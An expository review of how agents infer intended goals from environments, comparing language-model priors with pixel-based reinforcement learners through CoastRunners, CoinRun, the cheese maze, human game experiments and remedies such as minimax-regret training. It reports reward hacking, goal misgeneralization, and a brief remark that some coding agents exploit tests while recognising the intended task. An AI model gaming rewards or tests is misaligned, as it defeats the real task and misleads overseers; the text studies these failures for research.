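# Inferring Intended Behaviour from an Environment: Language Priors Compared with Learning from Pixels

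## What an environment can tell an agent about its purpose

Most environments that people build for artificial agents have a purpose, and in many of them that purpose is easy to see. A person playing a video game with a course, rival boats and a finishing line can tell that it is a racing game without being told. Inferring intended behaviour from an environment means working out what its designer wanted done there, based on what the environment contains and how it responds. Some artificial agents attempt this using only screen images and a score, while others draw on knowledge from large amounts of human text.

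CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game, is the usual example of an environment where an agent failed to learn the intended behaviour. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent the company trained on the game. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, but OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

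The learning itself worked. The points for targets changed the optimal behaviour (Google DeepMind, 2020), so circling was the correct solution to the problem the score defined. Clark and Amodei do not specify what the agent observed, but even a perfect view of the course would hardly have helped, because nothing linked what the agent saw to a reason to finish.

### Reward, pixels and text

The CoastRunners agent learned by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a numerical score. In the standard description, which Murphy (2024) gives in *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent receives an observation from its environment, chooses an action and receives the next observation. The rule by which it chooses is its policy. A reward function R attaches a number to each action a in each state s, and training adjusts the policy π so as to make the expected sum of these numbers as large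 as possible:

V(π) = E( R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) )

The designer's purpose appears in this formula only so far as R captures it.

A pixel-based learner starts from scratch and receives its observations as grids of colour values. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks of this kind to play arcade-like games using only the screen and the reward. Such a network receives a coin as a patch of coloured pixels that may or may not precede a reward. It has had no training on the word "coin", on money, or on other games in which people collect coins.

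Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns general patterns from a large body of data before anyone gives it a particular job. As Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, a large language model learns the statistical patterns of text well enough to predict which words are likely in context, and a vision-language model handles images and text together. Human text is full of remarks about what things are for and what people try to do, such as that keys open doors and that people who enter races try to finish them. The expectations about objects, activities and goals that a model acquires in this way are its language prior. The language prior allows a model to use semantic cues, which are names, pictures or depicted activities whose ordinary meaning hints at what an environment is for.

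### Identification, adoption and execution

An agent that sets out to do what the designer of a race wanted has to work out that the designer wanted the race finished (identification), act for the sake of that goal (adoption), and steer well enough to get round the course (execution). An agent can do some of these without the others. For example, a pixel-based learner with a well-chosen reward may pursue the intended goal without representing anybody's intentions.

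An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah, Varma and colleagues, separates lack of skill from pursuit of the wrong goal. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode, and in training it was often accompanied by a bot that visited them in the correct order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of skill. When they replaced the bot with one that always took a wrong order, the agent navigated the obstacles as well as before, but it followed the bot from one penalty to the next, although it could observe the penalties, and scored far worse than a random policy.

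The training reward in that experiment was correct. "Follow the partner" was a proxy goal, which earned the same reward as the intended goal during training but not afterwards. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations even though its training reward was correct. CoastRunners is a case of reward hacking, where an agent exploits a flawed reward or test to earn a high score in a way the designer did not intend. Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives: the designer's wishes, the reward actually used and the resulting behaviour. In reward hacking, the reward does not match the designer's wishes, while in goal misgeneralization, the behaviour does not match the reward.

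Behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether an agent has failed to identify its intended purpose or failed to adopt it. An agent that steers its boat in circles in a lagoon may not know that the game is a race, or it may know and prefer the points. The second explanation is far-fetched for the 2016 agent, but it is a serious possibility for language models, since some coding agents exploit a test while recognising the task its author intended.

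Poor execution can also hide an agent's goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a small grid and told it to walk to a goal square. They then trained classifiers on the model's internal activity to reconstruct where it located itself, the walls and the goal. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so an inaccurate internal map may explain many of the model's errors. This figure is rough, because the classifiers identified only around 70 percent of the cells correctly and a wrong move can be right on an inaccurate reconstruction by chance.

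We therefore need to check which of the three each later case measures. A game score reflects all three at once. A question such as "What is this room for?" tests only identification.

### The odds between two goals

Identification is inference from evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its form. Take two candidate goals, A and B, and let D stand for everything the agent has observed, rewards included. Then:

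P(A | D) / P(B | D) = P(A) / P(B) × P(D | A) / P(D | B)

The posterior odds on the left-hand side are how strongly the agent should favour goal A over goal B after seeing the data. They equal the prior odds, which are how strongly it favoured A over B beforehand, times the likelihood ratio, which compares how well the two goals predict the data.

Suppose every training level of a game has a coin at its right-hand end, as in the version of CoinRun that Langosco and colleagues used. "Get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" then predict the same rewards. Each level therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so do a million levels combined. More training can improve the agent's skill, but it cannot change the odds between the two goals, so the prior determines which one the agent favours.

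In an invented example, the prior favours a wrong goal by 50 to 1, and each informative observation is five times as probable under the right goal as under the wrong one, independently of the others. One observation reduces the odds to 10 to 1 and a second to 2 to 1, so the wrong goal still leads. A third makes them 2.5 to 1 in favour of the right goal, since 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 and 125 / 50 = 2.5. The right goal's probability has then risen from about 2 percent to about 71 percent. If the prior had been 1,000 to 1 against the right goal, five observations would have been enough to put it ahead. The number required grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds, so a few informative observations can correct even a badly mistaken prior, but no amount of uninformative data can.

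*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can produce a policy that pursues a proxy goal if too few levels distinguish that goal from the true one. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal, so such levels never provide a training signal against the proxy. Suppose distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, total reward ranges from 0 to 1, and training ends with a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the proxy on every level can meet that standard, because it loses at most α. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but does not predict which policy training will find.

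What an agent infers about its purpose from an environment depends on something like a prior, and a pixel-based learner has one too, although nobody wrote it down. Training arrives at one network out of many that would fit the data, without computing odds between goals. Shah and colleagues attribute which network results to chance and to inductive biases, the built-in tendencies of a model and its training method to favour some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy when the proxy relies on simpler features than the intended goal or brings reward more often. The pixel-based learner's prior is therefore about what a network learns easily, while the language-based agent's prior is about what people usually want. The language-based prior ought to be the better guide in most environments that people design, but it should do worse where a designer has used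 familiar objects in unfamiliar ways.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) extends the Bayesian reading by treating the written reward as evidence. A designer writes a reward with a particular training environment in mind, so the agent should ask which true goals would have led a reasonably competent designer to write it. In the paper's example, a robot's reward favours reaching a target and prefers dirt paths to grass. Because the training map contains no lava, a reward that also penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot should therefore consider both rewards equally likely and, if it plans cautiously, avoid lava if it encounters any.

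Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention the boat race among their motivating cases, but their formula fits it badly. The formula is based on the assumption that pursuing the reward in the training environment leads to roughly what the designer wanted. In CoastRunners, pursuing the reward led to the lagoon. Taken literally, the formula would make this evidence that OpenAI wanted the boat to hit targets. We can reject that conclusion because we know that people who build race courses want races, but that knowledge has to enter the formula through the prior.

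Clark and Amodei proposed that an agent with experience of many similar games might infer a "common sense" reward function that prioritises finishing. They also noted that an agent used to racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might remain as careless in a setting with higher stakes. Prior knowledge can also come from text. *Language and Experience* (2025) describes an earlier system, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in which a large language model supplies the prior for Bayesian inference about goals.

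### Goals in words and goals in the surroundings

Designers often tell an agent what to do. Schoepp and colleagues define a language-conditioned policy as one that chooses actions based on the state and a text, such as an instruction. Language-conditioned reinforcement learning also includes methods in which text shapes the reward. An inferred goal is one that no text names, so the agent has to work it out from its surroundings. If a model reaches a goal named in its prompt, that is weak evidence that it would have identified the goal unaided.

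An agent does not strictly need language to infer intended behaviour from its surroundings. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. In one simulated test, the robot started with a reward function that was zero everywhere, in an environment with three apple trees and a basket containing two apples. The algorithm inferred which preferences would have led a person to put those apples in an empty basket. It assigned a positive value to apples in the basket, so the robot began harvesting them.

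The researchers wrote the algorithm's features, such as "apples in baskets", by hand and gave it the environment's rules and earlier state. The method also depended on traces of human choice. In another test, no sensible route would have taken the person near a vase, so the intact vase was no evidence that the person cared about it, and the robot broke it. A language prior could fill that gap, because people write about broken vases often enough.

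The same prior can interfere with a stated goal. Arghal and colleagues added a key to some of their grids, marked K and explained in the prompt. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, GPT-OSS-20B reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67 percent of the time. Its success rate fell from about 76 percent without the key to 71 percent with it, but that difference is too small to mean much with roughly a hundred pairs of runs.

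Arghal and colleagues conjecture, plausibly, that an association between keys and progress in games competes with the goal in the prompt. But their control grids had no key, so the comparison cannot show whether the attraction is specific to keys or would apply to any odd letter on the map. Testing this requires either masking, which removes an environment's semantic cues but keeps its rules, or reversal, which replaces the cues with misleading ones.

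### Where a language prior enters an agent

Schoepp and colleagues sort the uses of pretrained models in reinforcement learning into agent, planner and reward. Murphy also counts processing inputs and predicting what the environment will do next. Three uses matter most for inferring intended goals.

A language model can be the policy itself. The software around it, called the harness, gives it observations as text or images, keeps its notes, and reads its output as the next action to pass on. The language prior then affects identification, adoption and execution together, which makes a poor result hard to diagnose. Diagnosis is harder still because problems caused by the harness can be mistaken for failures of the model.

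The language model can instead supply goals or rewards for training a separate learner. It can propose sub-goals, score behaviour or write a reward function as code. The model infers the intended behaviour, while the learner pursues whatever earns reward and has to acquire the skill by practice. If the model infers the wrong behaviour, the reward will be flawed, and the learner may exploit the flaw, as the boat did in the lagoon.

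Finally, the prior can enter as a representation, where the pretrained model converts observations into features and an ordinary policy network learns from them. *MIRA* (2026) describes how this shapes the agent's representation early in training and can make learning simpler. If the features already distinguish coins from walls, "get the coin" becomes an easier rule to learn, which may change the odds that the agent learns it rather than "reach the right-hand end". The agent must still learn from the reward alone that coins are worth having.

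## People playing a video game with its objects disguised

An experiment on people gives the clearest demonstration of masking and reversal. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a browser platform game and redrew its objects in several ways while keeping its goal and reward the same. In the original version, the player steers a figure across platforms and up ladders, past spikes and an angry pink creature, to a key and then to a door. The player earns a reward only by reaching the door with the key, which ends the game. Touching the creature, jumping on the spikes or falling below the lowest platform resets the game.

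The researchers recruited a separate group of 120 people online for each version, paid them a dollar for finishing and gave them up to 30 minutes. They told the players to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but not what finishing involved. Everybody had a reason to look for the end of the game, so there was little doubt that they would try to reach it, but they had to work out for themselves where it was and how to get there alive.

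### Masked and reversed objects

The masked version replaced the objects and ladders with blocks of uniform colour. In the reversed version, the creature and the spikes looked like coins and ice creams, the ladders looked like fire, and the key and the door looked like spikes and enemies. To finish this version, a player had to avoid what looked like rewards and walk into what looked like dangers. The table gives the averages per player for these and four other versions.

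| Version | What the player saw | Minutes | Deaths | Distinct game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Recognisable objects | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Masked | Plain blocks instead of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Reversed | Dangers drawn as treats, key and door drawn as dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Hidden objects | Coloured blocks all along the platforms, most of them decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
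| Disguised surfaces | Recognisable objects, but empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Disguised surfaces, no two alike | The same, with a different texture for every platform and ladder | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Everything masked | No usable visual cue to objects, meanings or surfaces | about 20 | 40 | about 9 times the original |

Masking the objects more than doubled the playing time and more than tripled the deaths. Reversed cues were worse than no cues, with players taking almost two minutes longer than in the masked version. A player who meets a plain block has little reason to expect either a prize or a death, whereas a player who meets an ice cream starts out thinking danger is very unlikely and needs evidence to change that belief. Dying is strong evidence, which may be why players died only 2.6 more times on average in the reversed version than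 in the masked one.

It is hard to say how much of the extra time came from mistaking the goal. The reversal changed the dangers, ladders, key and door together, so a player could lose time by avoiding the door or by dying after touching a danger that looked like an ice cream.

### Who fetched the key first

Playing time is a poor measure of how well players identify the goal. Another version of the game looked the same as the original, but players had to alternate the left and right keys to climb a ladder. The goal was as obvious as before, but the average time doubled to 3.6 minutes.

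Dubey and colleagues looked at whether players reached the key or the door first. Both are visible from the start in the original game, so anyone who knows that keys open doors should go to the key first, and nearly everyone did. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. The layout was the same in both versions, so the difference must come from the objects' appearance.

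Players of the masked version also took longer to reach the door once they had the key, even as a share of their total playing time, so they were not just slower at everything. The researchers conclude that without recognisable objects people could not infer what the game rewarded and had to explore instead. The evidence supports this, although it concerns a step towards the goal rather than the goal itself. They report no such count for the reversed version, which would have shown directly how often people go to the wrong place because of a misleading picture.

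The experiment measures how much prior knowledge helps players, whatever its source. The players knew about keys partly from language, but also from using them and probably from other games. A language model that learned about keys from text might not apply that knowledge as readily to a key on a screen.

### Expectations that do not depend on meaning

The hidden-objects version took players longer than the reversed one, although nothing in it was misleading. In the masked game, a player who bumps into one important block can guess that the other blocks matter too. The decoys in the hidden-objects version make that guess useless. Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most important prior is expecting things that stand out to be worth visiting. They rank the expectation that similar-looking things behave alike second, ahead of knowledge of what particular objects are for.

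This ranking is less certain than it looks. The hidden-objects version also removes the objects' meanings, so its time has to be compared with the 4.3 minutes of the masked game. Hiding the objects added 3.4 minutes to that time, while masking their meanings had added 2.5. Similarly, disguising the surfaces added 2.9 minutes, and then making every surface different added another 2.9. The decoys also gave players many more places to search, regardless of what they expected of objects.

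The researchers note that infants have a primitive notion of objects by about two months and begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, but recognise individual objects quickly and accurately only towards the age of two. The earliest of these abilities can hardly come from language, so part of a person's advantage over a pixel-based learner is something that pretraining on text would not supply.

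When everything was masked, the players moved almost at random. So many people gave up that the researchers raised the payment to $2.25, and many of those who played said they could solve the game only by memorising it. The 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty if it leaves out the people who quit.

Even these players still knew that things fall downwards and that the left arrow moves a figure to the left. When Dubey and colleagues either turned the original game on its side, so that things fell sideways, or reversed the arrow keys, the average time rose to about three minutes in each case.

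### The same test on a pixel-based learner

The full game was too hard for the reinforcement learners of the time, so the comparison with a machine used a smaller one. In it, a robot has to climb past fire and pink enemies to a princess, and the only reward comes at the end. Forty people finished it in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 actions. Another forty people played a version with unrecognisable textures and needed about two minutes and 6,500 actions.

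Standard learning methods made almost no progress because they hardly ever reached the reward. Dubey and colleagues therefore used a curiosity-driven learner, which gives itself a bonus for reaching situations that it predicts badly. It needed about 4 million actions in both versions. People were about 1,300 times more efficient than the learner when they could recognise the objects and about 600 times more efficient when they could not. They kept most of their lead when the objects were disguised, but the experiment does not show how much of the remaining lead comes from other prior knowledge and how much from a better way of learning.

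The researchers also used the learner as a control, because a redrawn game might be harder simply because the picture is more cluttered. If so, a learner with no knowledge of keys or princesses should do worse too. They tested it on four altered versions of the small game. Masking meanings, hiding objects and disguising surfaces made no significant difference, but making similar things look different nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. They attribute this increase to the learner's convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere on the screen and so tends to treat similar patches alike. The pixel-based learner thus had a prior about visual similarity but none about what things are for.

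These control runs are weaker evidence than the human results. Dubey and colleagues averaged five successful runs per version, so the averages don't show whether a disguise made complete failure more common. Five runs could also be too few to detect a moderate difference.

The princess never helped the pixel-based learner, and a misleading picture would presumably not have hurt it. But the results also do not show that this learner is good at finding the intended goal, because the small game rewarded only one event and so, unlike CoinRun, had no proxy goal for the learner to pursue by mistake.

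In another game, people's expectations led them to miss rewards. The game contained a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in the empty space around them. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

As in the boat race, pursuing the apparent goal earned less than ignoring it. Whether the players were wrong depends on what the designer wanted. Dubey and colleagues had planted the hidden rewards, so by their standard the players stopped too early, but in most games that look like this one, the players would have been right.

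### Disguising only what the pretrained model sees

A pixel-based learner that ignores the meaning of objects cannot show what a machine gains from using it. In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay*, Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the disguise experiment on a learner that gets help from a pretrained model. Many reinforcement learners store their past experience and repeatedly train on samples from it. In this system, a small vision-language model processes short clips of the stored experience and selects which to replay more often.

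The disguise experiment used DoorKey, a grid world in which the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square, and is rewarded only when it reaches the goal. The researchers asked the model whether each 32-frame clip contained "a clear instance of goal satisfaction". They didn't name the goal or any object, so the model had to judge from the pictures what would count as success. Approved clips gradually rose to half of each training batch, and the rest was drawn at random from all the stored data.

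The help substantially improved learning with ordinary pictures. On the largest grid, a standard learner called DQN reached a best success rate of 100 percent with the help, averaged over five runs. It reached 24 percent when it rehearsed at random, and 80 percent with prioritised replay, an established method that favours the experiences whose outcome the learner predicted worst.

Sharony and colleagues then redrew only the frames that went to the vision-language model. In one condition they swapped the sprites, so that keys looked like lava and doors looked like boxes. In the other they replaced every object with an abstract, high-contrast texture. Both changes slowed learning and lowered the final success rate. With textures, the results also varied most between runs, and performance fell to the level of prioritised replay.

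This design isolates the prior better than the human experiment can. Disguising a game changes everything a human player sees, including the dangers to avoid. The DoorKey learner received the same symbolic description of the grid in every condition, under the same rules and reward, so only the pretrained model's judgments could have lowered its performance. Swapping in lava and boxes, which are ordinary sprites, also lowered performance, so trouble making out unfamiliar textures can't be the whole explanation.

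People did worse with misleading pictures than with meaningless ones, but the results give no sign that the learner did. This may be because the model's mistakes could do only limited damage. The model chose what the learner rehearsed, but half of every batch came from the whole store, and the reward still came from the game. In a separate test, the researchers replaced a random quarter of the approved clips with rejected ones, and the learner still succeeded every time. When they replaced half, its success rate fell to 40 percent. The disguises may therefore have spoiled a large share of the model's judgments, although systematic mistakes could do more harm than random ones.

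Even with ordinary pictures, the model did not identify the goal exactly. Sharony and colleagues compared its answers with the simulator's record and found that it had approved 185 clips in which the agent did not reach the goal. In 137 of these, the agent had picked up the key or opened the door. Those are useful moments to rehearse, so the mistake helped the learner. But getting the key is not the goal of the room, and a learner rewarded according to such judgments might have stopped there.

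Researchers can apply the same method to agents that receive text by changing an object's name instead of its picture. *TextAtari* (2025), for example, includes a condition that hides familiar game terms from language models. The ARC-AGI-3 games have no familiar objects to disguise.

### Reading a purpose from a layout

The arrangement of objects, like their names and pictures, can be evidence of what a designer wanted. Yang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From chopped to cooked*, asked people about small kitchens in the style of the video game Overcooked. Each kitchen had dispensers for tomatoes, onions and lettuce, one or two cutting boards, a plate and a delivery window. A cook could make either a tomato salad or an onion salad in each kitchen, so only the arrangement of the objects could reveal which one the designer had in mind.

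The researchers' model assumes that a kitchen makes its intended dish easier to prepare. A planning program estimates C(g), the smallest number of steps in which a cook can complete dish g. The probability that the designer intended g is then proportional to exp(−λ·C(g)), where λ sets how much a difference in steps matters. For two dishes, this gives:

P(tomato) / P(onion) = exp( λ × (C(onion) − C(tomato)) )

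If λ is 0.2, for example, and the tomato salad takes ten fewer steps, the odds in its favour are e², or about 7.4 to 1. Bayes' rule gives these odds for an observer who initially considers the dishes equally likely.

Yang and colleagues showed 18 kitchens to two groups of 50 people. One group estimated how long each salad would take to make, and the other judged which salad the designer had in mind. The difference between the first group's time estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the second group's average judgments. The planning program's step counts had a weaker correlation, 0.75, so people seem to have judged by how long the work looked rather than by the exact number of steps.

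Two other groups judged whether a kitchen was meant for one cook or two. Their judgments correlated only moderately (0.59) with the time a second cook would save. Adding the number of cutting boards to the prediction raised the correlation to 0.97. People apparently took a second board as a sign of a second cook, without imagining the two at work in any detail. Yang and colleagues tried this explanation only after seeing the weaker fit, so it needs a new test.

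The model's assumption also holds for people who design kitchens. In a second study, 200 participants placed a block of furniture in a kitchen to help a cook make a particular salad. Their placements varied with the salad and mostly saved the cook steps. Half of the participants believed that the cook would not know which salad to make. In one example, these participants typically blocked access to the onions, which left the cook only one possible dish. Overall, though, this belief affected placements much less than the choice of salad did. A model based only on saving steps predicted the placements better than one that also included communicating the dish to the cook. It seems a layout can reveal its purpose even when its designer is thinking mainly about efficiency.

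This kind of inference needs little knowledge of what tomatoes or cutting boards are called. An agent could do it with the rules of the kitchen, a planner and a list of candidate goals. The list is the difficult part, because an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to come up with the possible goals itself, whereas the participants chose between two that the researchers had named. A language prior may be most useful for generating this list.

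The assumption that the intended task is the easy one also fails in many games, because designers deliberately put obstacles in the way. In the platform game of Dubey and colleagues, the door is at the top, while falling off the lowest platform takes hardly any effort. Nobody would conclude that the designer wanted players to fall, but we can't explain this by counting the steps each outcome takes.

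## CoinRun and the cheese maze, with and without language

CoinRun has the kind of proxy goal that Dubey and colleagues' small game lacked. In this platform game, a figure starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. Langosco and colleagues modified CoinRun and two maze games to test whether agents would pursue such proxies. Later researchers have tried to prevent the resulting failures by changing the training levels or adding language.

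### Running past the coin

In the training levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching it ends the level and earns a reward of 10, the only reward available. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network agent on these levels with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, until it competently reached the end. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place and let the agent play without further training. The agent generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. It still got past the enemies and obstacles, so it had kept its skill but was not using it to get the coin.

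Every training level had a wall beside the coin, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall rather than to move right. To find out which, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it kept moving right and passed through.

PPO also trains a critic, a part of the agent that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually was in training. In a comparison of 950 images, a visible coin made no discernible difference to this estimate. The critic and the part that chose actions had therefore learned different proxies, neither of which was the coin. We can't assume that a pixel-based learner learns a single goal.

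Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for distinguishing this failure from mere incompetence. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the path an agent takes. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward function R, and the other is that it is a "device" d, a fixed rule with no goal:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here η is the prior weight of each reward function or device. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns a low reward in the new environment while p_agent(τ) is on average larger than p_device(τ).

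In a small grid world, one policy walked to the place where the goal had been in training. The negative log probability was 14.1 for the agent explanation and 30 for the device explanation, where a lower number means a better explanation. For a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved, the numbers were 72 and 69, so the test correctly classed it as a device. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and for CoinRun they relied on watching what the agent did.

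### Getting the coin by accident

An agent that runs right will often hit a coin that happens to be in its way. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent with the coin always on the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random positions. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them.

Their baseline, a simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right, got the coin in 55.50 percent of levels. The trained agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points could easily come from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck, as the researchers suggest. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

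Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, based on how often a policy would touch a coin it could not see. Even their agent trained without moved coins misgeneralised less often than this baseline, so the coin may have attracted it slightly. However, the two papers' percentages are not comparable.

Armstrong and colleagues mainly wanted to test a remedy, a proprietary algorithm called ACE from Armstrong's company, Aligned AI. ACE collected images from 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward there, and compared them with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. It then produced two candidate reward functions that fitted the training data, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. The researchers propose showing a person a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and asking which is correct.

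After the coin candidate was selected, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using that candidate as its reward. It then got the coin in 71.70 percent of the test levels. A version that used the average of the two candidates, with neither selected, got it in 65.42 percent.

The more than fourfold improvement reported for the first result is a ratio of leads over the random baseline (16.20 points against 3.63). The agent's success rate rose by 12.57 points.

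The method shows that an algorithm working from images can find the right candidate without knowing what coins are. The algorithm had no reason to prefer that candidate, but one bit of information from a person was enough to select it. A language prior might supply the same bit, though this experiment did not test that.

### Does the agent represent the coin?

The standard agent may not distinguish the coin from its surroundings. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) investigated this by letting a CoinRun agent ask for help. Whenever a measure of the agent's uncertainty crossed a threshold, a second agent, trained on levels with moved coins, chose the next action. The first agent rarely asked for help near a coin in an unusual place, as it might have if it had noticed the coin. It asked most often at the right-hand wall,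 after it had already missed the coin.

Trinh and colleagues then trained two policies on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. The policy that received the screen image called the expert 11.4 percent of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The other policy received only the agent's internal features, taken from a late layer of its network, and called the expert 6.1 percent of the time with a coin present and 13.4 percent of the time without one. It had apparently learned to call the expert near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

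The researchers say their results suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. It might be that the second policy did not use a weak representation of the coin because ledges were a good enough guide. Training a classifier to detect the coin from the agent's internal features would be a more direct test.

If the researchers are right, "get the coin" may never have been available to the agent as a goal, because nothing in training had required its network to represent the coin. It would then be misleading to say that the agent considered two goals and chose the wrong one. Pretrained features could help the network represent the coin, a step that comes before working out what people want.

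### The cheese, the line and the keys

The cheese maze repeats the coin experiment in a different setting. A mouse has to find a piece of cheese, which is normally in a random place. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then moved the cheese. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

They also trained agents with the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner, and varied the size of that region. The agents found randomly placed cheese more often as the region grew, but they continued to rely on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always earned the reward.

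A second maze removes position as a clue by putting the reward, a yellow diagonal line, in a random place during training. The test maze contains a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent has to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, excluding trials where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem.

Whether this was a mistake depends on what the designer intended. Unlike a coin or a piece of cheese, a yellow diagonal line has no ordinary use that hints at the goal, so a language prior would help little here unless somebody also stated the goal.

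In keys-and-chests, the agent collects keys in a maze and uses them to open chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn a reward. The training mazes contain twice as many chests as keys, so every key is worth collecting, but the test mazes reverse that ratio, which makes half the keys useless.

The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally the keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen distracted it, and it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them. A person would know that the display shows keys the player already has. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it encountered keys more often than it earned the reward.

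Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in a grid world where apples earn a reward, monsters impose a penalty and shields give protection. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes after the monsters had gone. It collected fewer apples than an agent trained on the longer episodes. Unlike in CoinRun, the training data distinguished between the goals, because apples earned rewards and shields never did, but this evidence was too weak to stop the agent from valuing shields for their own sake.

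### More informative levels

The simplest remedy is to train on some levels where the two goals call for different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced misgeneralisation in CoinRun, and that a larger share helped more. On the Bayesian account, these are the levels that can change the odds between the two goals.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built grid-world versions of the cheese maze and keys-and-chests, where the agent receives a coded grid instead of screen images. In these versions, standard training led to the intended goal only when about 10 percent of levels distinguished it from the proxy. In another maze, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1 percent was enough.

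Their remedy makes training concentrate on informative levels. It is based on regret, which is how much less reward a policy π gets on a level θ than the best possible policy would get there:

G(π, θ) = max_π′ V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Standard training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training instead lets an adversary choose the mix that gives the current policy the most regret, and trains the policy to minimise this worst-case regret. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there but high regret when it is elsewhere. The adversary therefore keeps moving it away from the corner until the mouse learns to look for the cheese.

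In theory, this rules out goal misgeneralisation on every level the adversary can choose. If the policy can observe the whole level, some policy acts optimally on every level and so has zero worst-case regret. If training finds a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum, that policy loses at most ε compared with optimal behaviour on any mix of these levels, which standard training does not guarantee.

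In practice, the adversary has to find the informative levels and estimate the regret on them. The methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested store levels with high estimated regret, and the more advanced one, ACCEL, also edits these levels to make similar ones. All versions learned to pursue the cheese in the corner maze when only 1 percent of levels were informative.

In keys-and-chests, however, ACCEL did worse than standard training when it had to estimate regret from experience. It treated the best score so far on a level as the best possible score. An agent seldom gets a high score by chance when there are few chests, so the estimate was too low on the levels that mattered. When the researchers supplied the exact best possible score, ACCEL pursued the intended goal in all three environments, even with only one informative level in 100,000. With no informative levels, it could succeed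 only if its edits could create them.

This remedy uses no language and does not require anyone to know the proxy in advance. But it requires a reward that is correct on the unusual levels and the ability to train on them. The designer still has to decide what counts as success on those levels, which an agent with a good prior would ideally infer.

### Telling the agent to collect the coin

A designer could also state the goal in words. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2023), in *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards*, tested this with imitation learning, in which a policy learns to reproduce an expert's actions. They trained the policy on 500 CoinRun games recorded from a trained agent, with the coin always at the far right. They also gave the policy the instruction "The goal is to collect the coin." When they moved the coin, the policy often failed to collect it.

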